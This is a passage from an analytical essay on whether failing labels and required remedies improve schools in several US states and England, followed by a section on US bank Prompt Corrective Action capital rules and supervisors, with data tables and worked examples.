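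Louisiana's reforms also emphasised needs assessments and technical assistance, so planning alone may not explain Kentucky's success. Kentucky officials may have done the work more thoroughly, as the state had a reputation for adopting reforms early and carrying them out well. That is plausible given how many states had failed to follow through on their plans, but it is hard to test with one success. Kentucky's result also covers only 2013–14, the first full school year of the reforms, so it doesn't show whether the gains lasted.

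A broader study suggests that Kentucky was the exception. *The Implications of No Child Left Behind's Waivers* (2026) found that designated schools in waiver states did worse than undesignated ones by an average of 0.044 SD, a small difference that would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 48th percentile. The study also cautions that this average does not show the full results. For example, it could hide differences between states, since the separate state studies found gains in Kentucky but none in Louisiana.

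### A red rating and a formal designation

California schools can receive two labels for weak performance under the current law. The state gives every school a colour for each measure of performance, from red at the bottom to blue at the top. These colours are highly visible but carry no direct consequences. The federal CSI designation combines several measures and attracts less attention, but it does carry consequences. In *The Effects of School Accountability Ratings in California Under ESSA*, Atchison, Le Floch and colleagues (2025) studied both labels over the same years. They found that a red rating improved the outcome it rated, while a CSI designation had no significant effect.

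The federal review of that paper, What Works Clearinghouse's *The Effects of School Accountability Ratings in California under ESSA* (2026), gives results for four yearly samples. The table compares schools rated red for graduation, or for college and career readiness, with schools just above the relevant cut-off.

| Sample | Graduation, red schools | Graduation, just above | University-entry courses completed, red schools | University-entry courses completed, just above |
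| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 78.9% | 76.8% | 17.5% | 13.7% |
| Year 2 | 80.3% | 76.1% | 19.7% | 14.5% |
| Year 3 | 78.5% | 73.1% | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| Year 4 | 82.7% | 80.4% | 22.0% | 13.7% |

The red schools did better in all eight comparisons, by a simple average of 3.5 percentage points for graduation and 5.4 for university-entry courses. Only four of the eight differences are statistically significant on their own, but the pooled result is significant for both outcomes. An orange rating for graduation, one step above red, also had a significant positive effect overall, though the yearly differences were about one point. The What Works Clearinghouse accepted the study "with reservations" because many schools had dropped out of the analysis, but the remaining groups were similar enough at the start to compare. Schools have some say in who graduates, so a higher graduation rate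 does not necessarily mean that pupils learned more.

Atchison and colleagues suggest two reasons why the colours worked better. A red rating concerns a single measure, so the principal knows what to improve, and its visibility may create urgency. Their evidence is a survey of principals and interviews with district administrators, which can make the explanation plausible but can't establish it. The CSI result also needs care, because a significant effect for one label and a non-significant effect for another don't prove that the two effects differ, especially when the cut-offs compare different sets of schools.

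A less flattering explanation for the CSI result is that the designation changed very little. AIR's *Is ESSA Accountability Playing Out as Intended?* found that in California, Florida and Ohio, principals of CSI schools were more likely than those of other low-performing schools to report help with their improvement plans, but no more likely to report help with teacher training, parental engagement or choosing teaching materials. Nationally, CSI schools received only about $300 more per pupil than other schools. Some principals said that almost no improvement activities were a major focus at their schools, while another group reported an average of 16. EdTrust (2026), an education advocacy group that interviewed state officials, still calls meaningful support for identified schools an unfulfilled promise.

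Another problem in Ohio was that the system used 23 measures, and about half of the principals there said they did not understand how the state identified underperforming schools. The project's summary, the Institute of Education Sciences' *The Impact of CSI Designation in Multiple Measure ESSA Accountability Systems*, cites the California paper as evidence that accountability can sometimes work. It cites the Ohio paper as evidence that unclear information can be an obstacle and that CSI schools probably did not get enough extra support to bring about change. Only 107 of the 285 CSI schools in the Ohio sample were designated for being in the bottom 5%, so a comparison around that cut-off could easily miss a modest effect. *School Improvement Grants in Ohio* (2018) reports better results from an earlier federal programme, in which turnaround efforts with federal grants raised reading and mathematics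 scores by up to 0.20 SD.

Early gains may also disappear. *Evaluating the Impact of ESSA School Improvement Activities on Academic Outcomes*, a conference paper on the schools that one state identified in 2022, reports that achievement rose after CSI designation but that the gains faded and may have reversed. This is another reason not to judge these schemes by how many schools leave the list. The California School Boards Association's *GAO report explores challenges and tips for exiting comprehensive support* cites a US Government Accountability Office finding that 46% of the CSI schools named in 2019–20 had exited by 2022–23. Some would have exited anyway, because schools identified after an unlucky year tend to score better later. Luck probably doesn't explain all the exits, though, because it should help small schools most, and medium-sized and large schools were more likely to exit.

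### Failing an inspection in England

In England in the 2000s, the failing label depended on an inspector's judgement as well as on test scores. Inspectors from Ofsted, the national inspectorate, observed lessons, examined records and talked to staff and pupils. They rated the school on many criteria and gave it an overall verdict. *How should we treat under-performing schools?* (Allen and Burgess, 2012) compared secondary schools that just failed their inspection with those that just passed between 2002–03 and 2008–09.

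The detailed ratings didn't completely determine the verdict, so Allen and Burgess used a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity. This method is for cases where crossing the line makes failure more likely but not certain. It divides the jump in later results by the jump in the chance of failing. If results were 0.05 SD higher just below the line and schools there were 50 percentage points more likely to fail, the estimated effect of failing would be 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10 SD.

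The actual estimate was also around 0.10 SD, equivalent to a pupil scoring one grade higher in one or two of their best eight exam subjects. Results changed little in the first year after the inspection. Most of the gain came in the second year and lasted into the third, which makes sense because the exams follow two-year courses. Results also improved in compulsory subjects such as English and mathematics, so moving pupils to easier courses does not explain the whole gain.

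The schools received very little help. Those that failed narrowly got a "Notice to Improve", which typically brought bad publicity in the local press, an instruction to do better, a monitoring visit after six to eight months and another full inspection after about a year. They had ten working days to submit a revised plan. Ofsted invited the head teacher to an optional improvement seminar. Allen and Burgess think the stigma probably mattered most to heads and governors.

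The gains went mainly to pupils of middle and high ability, and pupils of lower ability benefited little. Schools received a Notice to Improve if inspectors thought their leaders could improve them. Ofsted put worse cases into "special measures", a separate regime with more visits, under which managers could lose their jobs or the school could close. Allen and Burgess do not claim that their result applies to those schools.

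### Why some labels worked

Publicity helps to explain the results in Florida, New York, California and England, where parents and local newspapers could easily understand a bad rating. But it isn't enough on its own, because Louisiana's F was just as public and had no measurable effect. The threat of sanctions doesn't explain why some ratings worked and others didn't, since California's schools improved without that threat, while Louisiana's faced a possible state takeover. Money doesn't explain it either, because Kentucky's Focus Schools improved without any new federal funding.

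The best explanation for the mixed results is probably that schools improved when the label identified what to fix and somebody then made sure that they acted. A red rating in California identified the problem. Kentucky required detailed plans and helped schools carry them out, and English inspectors diagnosed a school's faults and returned within a year or so. The CSI designation, by contrast, combined many measures and came with little practical help. But Louisiana's scheme also promised needs assessments and technical assistance, so this explanation fits it only if officials failed to deliver them. Dee and Dizon-Ross suspect that officials did fail, but no study has directly compared a well-run version of a scheme with a badly run version of the same scheme.

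The individual findings are more certain than any explanation of why they differ. Most come from credible comparisons of schools on either side of a cut-off, and they show that a failing label can improve schools near the cut-off but often doesn't. Most of the explanations were proposed after the results were known, and there are so few places to compare that several fit about equally well. California offers the best comparison because both labels applied there, but the labels differed in visibility, clarity and consequences, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. A state could learn more by randomly choosing which labelled schools near the cut-off also receive detailed guidance and follow-up visits.

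The evidence is thinnest for the worst schools. Bonilla and Dee left out Kentucky's Priority Schools because there were too few to study, and most of the other estimates compare schools that differed only slightly. Hemelt and Jacob report that Dougherty and Weiner found no effect of Priority status at the cut-off over two years in Rhode Island. There were signs that the state's lowest-performing schools then fell further behind other schools under sanction.

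## Which required remedies improve failing schools?

A school that receives a failing label still has to find a way to improve. American states have required a wide range of remedies, from writing a plan to replacing half the teachers, so researchers can compare the remedies as well as the labels.

### The menu

The mildest remedy is a written improvement plan. A state may add money, coaching for the principal and teachers, or a longer school day. Harsher remedies include replacing the principal or the teachers, handing the school to an outside operator, putting it under state control, or closing it.

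Under President Obama, the federal government combined these remedies into four models. A failing school had to adopt one of them to get a School Improvement Grant (SIG). The grant programme received $3 billion in 2009. *The Effects of Race to the Top School Turnaround in North Carolina* (Henry and Guthrie, 2019) describes what each model required.

| Model | Principal and teachers | Who runs the school | Other requirements |
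| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformation | New principal; teachers may stay | The district | Stricter teacher evaluation, training, a new curriculum, more learning time |
| Turnaround | New principal, who may rehire at most half the staff | The district | Fewer, because the principal has more freedom |
| Restart | The new operator decides | A charter or other outside organisation | Former pupils may re-enrol |
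| Closure | All lose their posts | Nobody | Pupils move to other schools in the district |

Over 70% of SIG schools chose transformation, the least disruptive of the four.

### What the average programme achieved

*Improving Low-Performing Schools*, by Schueler, Asher and colleagues, combines 141 estimates from 67 studies of programmes that began after No Child Left Behind became law. Just over half of the estimates are for attempts to overhaul existing schools. The rest are for labels, closures and conversions to charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run.

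| Outcome | Average effect (SD) | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, tests used to judge schools | 0.062 | Yes |
| English, tests used to judge schools | 0.016 | No |
| Science and mathematics, low-stakes tests | 0.068 | Yes |
| English and social studies, low-stakes tests | 0.088 | Yes |
| Attendance | 0.108 | No |
| Graduation | 0.044 | No |

The gain on high-stakes mathematics tests would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The low-stakes results suggest that schools did more than drill pupils for the state test, because drilling alone would be unlikely to raise scores on other tests. But these results come from far fewer studies, so the larger effect in English may only reflect which programmes those studies covered.

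The effects also vary a lot around these averages. Schueler and colleagues estimate that the true effects in mathematics have a standard deviation of 0.071 across studies. If those effects follow a bell curve, roughly one programme in five would lower mathematics scores. In English, where the average effect is smaller, more than one in three would lower scores.

The researchers coded 14 features to find out what the better programmes had in common. Extra learning time and replacing teachers (usually at least 35% of them) were associated with larger gains in both subjects. Replacing principals was associated with smaller gains after controlling for the other features, although the difference was significant only in English. Tutoring, coaching, new curricula, extra money and a change of governance showed no significant relationship with results.

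The evidence for these findings is weaker than the evidence for the averages. The researchers highlighted any difference that luck alone would produce less than one time in ten. With 14 features each tested in two subjects, two or three differences would pass even if no feature mattered. Luck is a less likely explanation for extra time and new teachers, which stood out in both subjects. A bigger problem is that nobody assigned the features at random. A district that can replace a third of its teachers probably has good applicants to choose from, and its schools might have improved more than others under any remedy.

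Programmes with more features also did better, by about 0.03 SD in mathematics for each additional feature. Schueler and colleagues caution that people may keep fuller records of programmes that worked. Adding more remedies can also fail. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes an attempt in Rhode Island that left pupils worse off, in which principals and teachers struggled to carry out so many reforms at once.

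Publication bias is another concern, because researchers may not write up a programme that had no effect, and journals may reject the paper if they do. Small, imprecise studies would then show suspiciously large gains. One of the review's two statistical tests found this pattern and the other did not. Working papers reported effects similar to those in journals, which offers some reassurance, but this comparison can't detect studies that nobody wrote up. The pattern could also arise without publication bias, because "school improvement" covers such different programmes.

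Redding and Nguyen (2020) reached similar conclusions from 35 studies, but the larger review also covers those studies, so this is not independent confirmation. They linked the transformation, turnaround and restart models to better test scores, but not closure. According to The Hechinger Report, graduation rates rose by almost 10 percentage points, attendance by nearly half a point, and test scores by a small amount, mostly from the second year onwards. The two reviews differ on replacing teachers, since Redding and Nguyen found successes both at schools that kept their staff and at schools that replaced them.

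### Two verdicts on the same grants

*School Improvement Grants* (Dragoset, Thomas and colleagues, 2017), the federal government's own evaluation of the grants, used a regression discontinuity and concluded that the grant-funded models had no impact on test scores, graduation or college enrolment. The sample included 480 low-performing schools in 22 states, according to Mathematica, the research company that led the work.

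*School Improvement Grants in Ohio*, however, used the same design in a single state and found gains of up to 0.20 SD in the second year. An earlier report on the same programme, *Ohio School Turnaround Interventions* (Carlson and Lavertu, 2016), estimated the advantage for funded schools at 0.10 to 0.15 SD a year. By one of its estimates, the gains added up to about 0.55 SD by 2014, enough to lift a pupil from the 5th percentile to the 14th. Graduation rates in the first group of funded schools rose by 7 to 9 percentage points.

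Both findings can hold because the federal study could not have detected an effect as large as Ohio's. Loeb (2017), in *Continued support for improving the lowest-performing schools*, calculates that for the study to detect an effect in mathematics, the grants would have had to close a third of the gap between the schools' pupils and the state's average pupil within a year, and 40% of it by the third year. If the gap was 0.8 SD, for example, pupils would have had to gain about 0.27 SD in the first year and 0.32 SD by the third. Very few school reforms achieve that. Loeb argues that such imprecise estimates did not justify a conclusion of "no impact", and she seems clearly right on this point.

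The federal study may also have compared schools that were doing much the same things. Dragoset and colleagues found that schools with a grant-funded model used 23 of the practices the programme promoted, while other schools used 20. Even if the practices work, three more might make only a small difference. Redding's explanation in The Hechinger Report is that the federal study looked at schools near the cut-off, while the very worst schools tended to gain more. That can't explain the contrast with Ohio, where the researchers also compared schools near a cut-off. Ohio may have run the programme better than the average state.

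California's results resemble Ohio's. Loeb cites a study by Thomas Dee that compared schools just eligible for a grant with schools that just missed out. The eligible schools began about 150 points below the state's target, and the programme closed 34 points, or 23%, of that gap. Loeb and two colleagues then studied one urban district in the state. The funded schools became better than others at keeping effective teachers, judged by their pupils' progress, relative to less effective ones. By the third year their teachers also reported 0.41 SD more support, such as useful feedback and visits to colleagues' classrooms. The odds that a family would name one of these schools as its first choice more than doubled.

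### The same requirements without the money

Ohio offers a useful comparison because its schools adopted much the same models with and without grant money. From 2012, Priority Schools that had not already had a grant had to adopt the models without one. Carlson and Lavertu found no clear effect on these schools' test scores, although graduation rates rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in the few high schools they could study. Principals and teachers left Priority Schools at higher rates than before, whereas schools that won grants generally had less turnover in the long run.

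Ohio's grants may have worked partly because of the money and partly because they went to schools whose districts wanted the remedy. Carlson and Lavertu point out that districts could decide not to apply if they expected the models to do no good, whereas Priority Schools had no choice. If that difference mattered, a compulsory version of the same remedy may work less well.

### Coaching without new staff in North Carolina

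North Carolina's first federally funded programme for failing schools replaced staff and sent about 150 coaches into districts and schools. Henry and Guthrie found that it produced modest to large gains in achievement in secondary schools but modest losses in elementary and middle schools.

A programme that began in 2015 dropped the requirement to replace anyone. *The Next Generation of State Reforms to Improve their Lowest Performing Schools* (Henry and Harbatkin, 2019) describes how it worked in 75 mostly rural schools.

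1. State officials spent two days at the school, observing lessons and interviewing staff, and wrote a report on its needs.
2. Over another day and a half, they took the staff through the report, looked for the causes of each problem and mapped out a plan.
3. Coaches then visited the principal, the teachers or both. The number and content of the visits varied widely.

Schools just above the cut-off had to write improvement plans too, so the study measures what the assessments and coaching added. In the first year, when coaching lasted only one semester, the study found no significant effect. In the second year, pupils in the coached schools made 0.13 standard deviations less progress than they otherwise would have, and teachers were 22.5 percentage points more likely to leave.

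High turnover can help if a school is getting rid of its weakest teachers. Henry and Harbatkin checked this using teachers' past results and evaluations and found no consistent sign of it. Teachers at every level of effectiveness seemed more likely to leave, apparently by choice. These departures don't explain the lower scores well, because many of the teachers who left in the second year had probably taught until after the tests. The study counts teachers who left during or at the end of the year, and pupils took most of their tests in the last ten days of the year. More plausibly, something about the programme both disrupted teaching and drove teachers away. In the published version of the study, Henry and Harbatkin link the decline in scores to the uneven timing of the needs assessments.

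North Carolina's results, like Louisiana's, cast doubt on whether planning explains Kentucky's gains, since North Carolina's schools also assessed their needs and planned with outside help.

### Takeovers and outside operators

Tennessee tried two remedies at once. It placed some failing schools in a new state-run body, the Achievement School District, which handed most of them to charter operators. It placed others in Innovation Zones, which local school districts managed. Henry and Guthrie cite a comparison by Zimmer, Henry and Kho, who found consistent moderate to large gains in the Innovation Zones over the first three years, but no consistent effect in the state-run district.

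Teachers may explain the difference. Henry and Harbatkin list the Innovation Zones among several successful programmes that replaced many teachers and often worked to recruit and keep good ones. New management can replace a school's entire staff, but that won't help if the replacements are no better. Carlson and Lavertu add that a school may take its better teachers from other schools in the same district, leaving those schools worse off. An evaluator who followed only the failing schools would miss that loss. Tennessee's schools did not enter the two programmes by lottery, so differences between the schools could also explain some of the contrast.

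Outside control has worked elsewhere. Carlson and Lavertu cite a study of Boston and New Orleans that found substantial gains in mathematics and reading when failing schools became charters, though both cities already had relatively strong charter schools. The Hechinger Report also lists Lawrence, Massachusetts, where a takeover covered the whole district, among the places with strong gains. Across the studies Schueler and colleagues reviewed, conversions to charter schools seemed to do better than other remedies, but they made up only 6% of the estimates and the difference was not significant. Replacing the people who run a failing school seems to work when somebody better is available. These studies measure only what happens after a takeover, so they would miss any improvement at other schools trying to avoid one.

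### Closures, and where the pupils went

Closing a failing school removes it from the figures immediately, but whether its pupils benefit depends largely on where they go next. Early this century, New York City closed 21 low-performing high schools and opened more than 200 small ones. Loeb cites a rigorous study that found that this substantially raised graduation rates. Carlson and Lavertu conclude from several studies, including their own, that displaced pupils can gain if their new school is enough of an improvement to outweigh the disruption.

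Redding and Nguyen found that school closures generally didn't help, and The Hechinger Report explains that in many areas no nearby school was much better. Schueler and colleagues also saw signs that displaced pupils did better if they moved to a more effective school, but had too few estimates to test this formally.

Closures can also harm pupils at the schools that take in the displaced pupils. In Michigan, Loeb reports, pupils from closed schools improved while some of those at the receiving schools did worse. Even a small loss per pupil can matter, because it may affect more pupils. Suppose 300 displaced pupils gain 0.05 SD each and 900 pupils at the receiving schools lose 0.02 SD each. The losses total 18 SD and the gains 15 SD, so the closure lowers achievement overall despite helping the pupils it was meant to help.

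Test scores don't measure all the harm that closing a school can do. Pupils at one closed high school told researchers that it had given them a sense of belonging and adults they trusted, and that the officials who closed it had ignored this. Closures are also politically risky. Loeb thinks they helped to end Michelle Rhee's time as head of the schools in Washington, DC. This suggests that a state may hesitate to close schools as a final sanction even where the law allows it.

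### Was the money enough, and did the gains last?

The California grants were worth about $1,500 per pupil, and Loeb judges that they produced more per dollar than reducing class sizes would have. The current law has no comparable grants, and CSI schools (the bottom 5%) get much less. In *Unpacking the Accountability Theory of Action*, Blair, Atchison and Le Floch (2024) compared CSI schools with other schools in the same districts and found that the extra spending was $150 per pupil in the first year and about $300, or 2.6%, in the second. Only about 60% of CSI schools received federal improvement money in the first year, partly because some states announced the labels too late. In roughly a third of states, CSI schools tended to spend less than other schools, probably because their less experienced teachers earned lower salaries.

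CSI schools in Ohio increased their spending by around $400 per pupil relative to other schools. The American Institutes for Research estimated that they would need about $5,500 more per pupil to come within 0.5 SD of the state's average results, and about $10,300 more to reach the average. Both estimates come from a model of how spending and pupils' needs relate to results across the state. They are uncertain because very few schools this poor achieve average results, so the model's estimates for them are extrapolations. But even if the lower estimate is five times too high, the schools would still need about $1,100 more per pupil, well above the $400 increase.

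The effect of extra money by itself is unclear. The Hechinger Report notes that most of the programmes in Redding and Nguyen's review came with large amounts of federal money, which could explain all of the gains. Schueler and colleagues found that programmes with new funding did no better than those without it, which is evidence against that explanation. But their measure records only whether a programme had extra funding, so it would treat $300 and $1,500 per pupil alike.

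Ohio's gains came mainly during the three years of the grants and then tapered off, though Carlson and Lavertu could not rule out a lasting advantage. They measured pupils' yearly progress, so the fading means that the schools stopped producing extra progress each year. Pupils may have kept what they had already gained. Henry and Guthrie describe a study of three schools in a large urban district where early gains in English disappeared as the schools lost enthusiasm for new methods. *Evaluating the Impact of ESSA School Improvement Activities on Academic Outcomes* found that gains after CSI designation also faded, which suggests that the current law has not solved the problem, though this evidence comes from only one state.

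### Effort or capacity?

An organisation can fall below a minimum standard through lack of effort, when its staff could do better with what they have, or through lack of capacity, when it doesn't have the people, money or knowledge to do better. Labels, deadlines and threats address only lack of effort.

AIR estimated that underfunding accounted for 71% of the gap between Ohio's CSI schools and the state average. It attributed the other 29% to inefficiency, meaning results worse than the model predicts for a school with the same funding and similar pupils. Lack of effort probably accounts for less than 29% of the gap, because a principal may not know how to spend money well, and the model also counts as inefficiency any disadvantage among pupils that the data miss. The split depends on the same uncertain extrapolation as the cost estimates, but it would have to be badly wrong for lack of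 effort to be the main cause.

The English schools that narrowly failed their inspections improved with little help, so they must have had room to try harder, but inspectors had already judged that their leaders could improve them. Requiring drastic reforms at Ohio's Priority Schools, which were in the bottom 5%, did not measurably raise test scores. The remedies with the best record, extra learning time and better teachers, both add capacity.

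So the weakest schools probably lacked capacity more than effort, while effort mattered more among those just below the line. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing different programmes in different places. Supplying capacity is harder than paying for it, as the coaching in North Carolina showed. The weakest schools also have different needs. About 13% of pupils in Ohio's CSI schools attend one that uses its money at least as well as the average school but is more than $10,000 per pupil short of what it needs. Another 9% attend very inefficient schools with little or no shortfall. A threat of closure might be enough to improve the second group, but it would not give the first group the money it lacks.

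## Do capital rules repair weak banks?

A bank that falls below its minimum standard lacks capital, and its supervisor can state the shortfall in dollars, whereas it is often hard to tell what a failing school lacks. A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus what it owes, and it comes mostly from shareholders' money and past profits the bank has kept. If a bank holds $100 of loans and owes its depositors $92, it can lose $8 before the depositors, or the government fund that insures them, lose anything.

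American supervisors once had wide discretion over banks short of capital, and preferred to work with them informally. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, examined 72 such cases. In about half, the bank neither rebuilt its capital nor fixed what had depleted it. The auditors judged that 37 cases called for stronger action, and found that banks were more likely to improve when supervisors used their strongest powers. They recommended a "tripwire" system, in which particular failings would force the supervisor to act. In December 1991 Congress passed a version of this called Prompt Corrective Action, which is probably the most complete example anywhere of a minimum standard with required remediation.

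### Five categories

The law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, sorts insured banks into five categories by capital and prescribes harsher treatment for each lower category. Its stated purpose is to resolve banks' problems at the least long-term cost to the insurance fund, so closing a weak bank cheaply counts as a success. The current thresholds for national banks are in *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

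| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
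| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets |

The leverage ratio divides capital by all of the bank's assets. The first three ratios divide it by *risk-weighted* assets, which count a business loan in full but a Treasury bond at zero. These three differ in how strictly they define capital. Common equity is little more than ordinary shares and retained profits, while total capital also includes some long-term debt and reserves against bad loans. A bank that fails any one of the four tests is undercapitalised, rather than adequately capitalised. The largest banks face a further leverage test that also counts commitments outside the balance sheet.

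Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets, half in Treasury bonds and half in business loans, and its only capital is $55 million of common equity. It then writes off loans $10 million at a time.

| Capital | Total assets | Leverage ratio | Total capital ratio | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $55 million | $1,000 million | 5.5% | 11.0% | Well capitalised |
| $45 million | $990 million | 4.5% | 9.2% | Adequately capitalised |
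| $35 million | $980 million | 3.6% | 7.3% | Undercapitalised |
| $25 million | $970 million | 2.6% | 5.3% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| $15 million | $960 million | 1.6% | 3.3% | Critically undercapitalised |

After the first loss, the bank still meets the minimum. But a bank below the top capital category faces limits on the interest it can offer and on the deposits it raises through brokers, according to *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), the enforcement manual of the FDIC, which insures deposits.

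The second loss makes the bank undercapitalised. It can no longer pay dividends, and it needs approval to grow, open a branch, buy a company or start a new line of business. It has 45 days to file a capital restoration plan, and the supervisor generally has 60 days to rule on it. The plan must set a capital target for each year, rest on realistic assumptions and not make the bank appreciably riskier. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, a requirement with no equivalent in school improvement plans. The guarantee is limited to 5% of the bank's assets ($49 million here) or the amount of the shortfall, whichever is less.

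After the third loss, the supervisor must take at least one action from a list that includes shrinking the bank and dismissing its directors. The law presumes that the supervisor will make the bank sell shares or merge, restrict the bank's dealings with affiliates and cap its deposit rates. Senior executives can't receive bonuses without written permission. An undercapitalised bank that fails to produce an acceptable plan, or to carry it out, is subject to the same rules.

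The fourth loss makes the bank critically undercapitalised, and the supervisor has 90 days to put it into receivership, which normally means closing or selling it. The supervisor can take another course if it documents why that would be better and the FDIC agrees, but it has to make the case again every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, in the quarter that starts 270 days after it entered the category, the supervisor must put it into receivership. The only exception is for a bank that is solvent, following its plan, profitable or moving towards profit, and reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that they don't expect it to fail.

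The hypothetical bank still has $15 million of capital on its books at this point. Closing a bank before its capital runs out should, in principle, cost the insurance fund little or nothing.

### Did weak banks rebuild their capital?

The number of commercial banks in the bottom three categories fell from 388 at the end of 1991 to 142 a year later, when the restrictions had only just taken effect, and to 48 by the end of 1993, according to *Assessing the Impact of Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Aggarwal and Jacques, 1998). The decline reflects exit as well as repair, because banks that failed or merged also dropped out of the count. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports 180 bank failures in 1992.

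Aggarwal and Jacques tried to isolate the law's effect using 2,552 banks with at least $100 million of assets. They compared changes in leverage ratios in 1992 and 1993 with those in 1991, before the law, allowing for each bank's size, profits, starting capital and ownership. They estimated changes in capital and risk together, since each can affect the other. Undercapitalised banks raised their ratios faster than other banks, and in 1992 the difference was larger than before the law.

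The size of the effect depends on a bank's starting leverage ratio. For an undercapitalised bank with a ratio of 3%, the estimates imply an additional rise in 1992 of 0.039 − 0.627 × 0.03 = 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points. The same calculation for 1991 gives 1.3 points, so the law itself would have contributed about 0.7 points, or about 0.4 with the study's other measure of risk. At least two-thirds of the rebound was therefore happening before the law, presumably partly through regression to the mean and partly because supervisors were already applying pressure.

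Aggarwal and Jacques found some evidence that banks forced to hold more capital took less risk. Economists had worried that these banks would take more risk to compensate. In 1991, risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets rose by 3.7 points at undercapitalised banks, relative to other banks. The share fell by 1.6 points in 1992 and by another 3.7 in 1993. The level of bad loans, their other measure of risk, mostly showed no significant change.

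The study has no comparison group of banks exempt from the law, and Aggarwal and Jacques caution that other new capital rules took effect at the same time. Banks that closed during a year have no year-end capital ratio, so the estimates cover only banks that survived. I read the study as decent evidence that the threat of sanctions made weak banks rebuild capital somewhat faster, in years when rising profits made that easier.

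### What happened in the financial crisis

Few banks got into trouble over the following years, and none failed between June 2004 and January 2007. Then the scheme faced its first severe test. GAO followed the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund. Only 30, about one in twenty, were open and neither undercapitalised nor on the problem list.

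This somewhat understates the recoveries, because more than a third of the banks had entered the scheme in the last 12 months of the period, during a weak economy, and some may have recovered later. But all 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. At the invented bank, that would be about $266 million, although its books showed $15 million of capital. The median loss was 29.1% at the 25 banks that failed without entering the scheme. After adjusting for the banks' condition before they failed, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower at those that had gone through the scheme, but the difference was not statistically significant.

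Book capital falls late because borrowers stop paying well before a bank writes off their loans. In early 2008, bad loans already made up 4.5% of assets at the banks that went on to fail, compared with 1.3% at similar healthy banks. By the time such losses lowered the capital ratio, little time was left to fix the bank. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less by then.

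Supervisors usually knew earlier that a bank was in trouble. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, more than 80% had been on a watch list before they failed, typically for 631 days. But in many cases the supervisor took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or entered the scheme. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding earlier triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. A review published by the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that regulators had applied the scheme appropriately but that its reliance on capital limited it.

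An earlier trigger would also catch more healthy banks. GAO modelled banks' risk of failure using bad loans, earnings and other warning signs. At the start of 2008, banks that later failed without entering the scheme had an average estimated 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with about 3% for healthy banks. The difference is useful, but if the model is right, four out of five banks with a 20% risk would survive the year. Forcing all of them to stop growing and raise capital would be expensive.

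GAO's comparison of losses also leaves out banks that never fell below the capital threshold. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold more capital than the rules require to avoid the scheme. If so, the scheme also benefited banks that never entered it, much as fear of a failing label may improve schools just above the cut-off.

### Restoring the ratio by shrinking

A bank can raise its leverage ratio by adding capital or shrinking its assets. After its second loss, the invented bank has $35 million of capital and $980 million of assets, and it needs a leverage ratio of 4%. About $4.4 million of new capital would be enough. It could also collect $105 million of loan repayments without making new loans and use the money to repay depositors. Its assets would then fall to $875 million, and its $35 million of capital would be 4% of that. Either step would also raise its total capital ratio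 above 8%.

Shareholders may well prefer the second route, even though it is 24 times as large. When a bank is close to failure, much of the benefit of new capital goes to its creditors, who become more likely to get their money back. Economists call this debt overhang.

In October 2011 the European Banking Authority told a group of large banks to reach a core capital ratio of 9% by the following June. It chose the largest banks in each country until they covered at least half of the national banking sector, so a bank might be included in one country when a bank of similar size elsewhere was not. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2019), in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, matched included banks with similar excluded ones and compared how they changed. The included banks raised their ratios by reducing their risk-weighted assets, without increasing their equity. They cut lending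 to companies and households.

Much of the burden fell on their borrowers. IWH's *Higher capital requirements*, a summary from the German research institute where Gropp works, reports that firms dependent on these banks grew by five percentage points less than others. Their investment growth was six points lower and their sales growth five points lower. Gropp suggests that regulators set the amount of equity a bank must have instead of the ratio, which would remove the incentive to shrink.

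A bank that shrinks by holding fewer risky loans against the same capital is safer. Whether the financial system is safer depends partly on who makes the loans instead, which may be a lender outside the rules. Banks can also raise their capital ratios without shrinking. Between 1991 and 1993, equity at American commercial banks grew by 28% and the ratio of equity to assets rose from 6.75% to 8.01%, so their assets grew by about 8%. Those banks had profits to retain, while the European banks had to meet a short deadline during a debt crisis.

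### Supervisors who hesitate

Even a numerical capital requirement depends on supervisors' judgement, because they decide how bad a bank's loans are and how hard to press its managers. In the United States, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses this rotation to compare how the two treat the same bank.

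Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks reported worse loans and higher capital ratios under federal supervision. States whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures. The researchers attribute the difference between state and federal supervisors partly to the weight state supervisors gave to the local economy and partly to differences in resources. They found no support for the theory that supervisors went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

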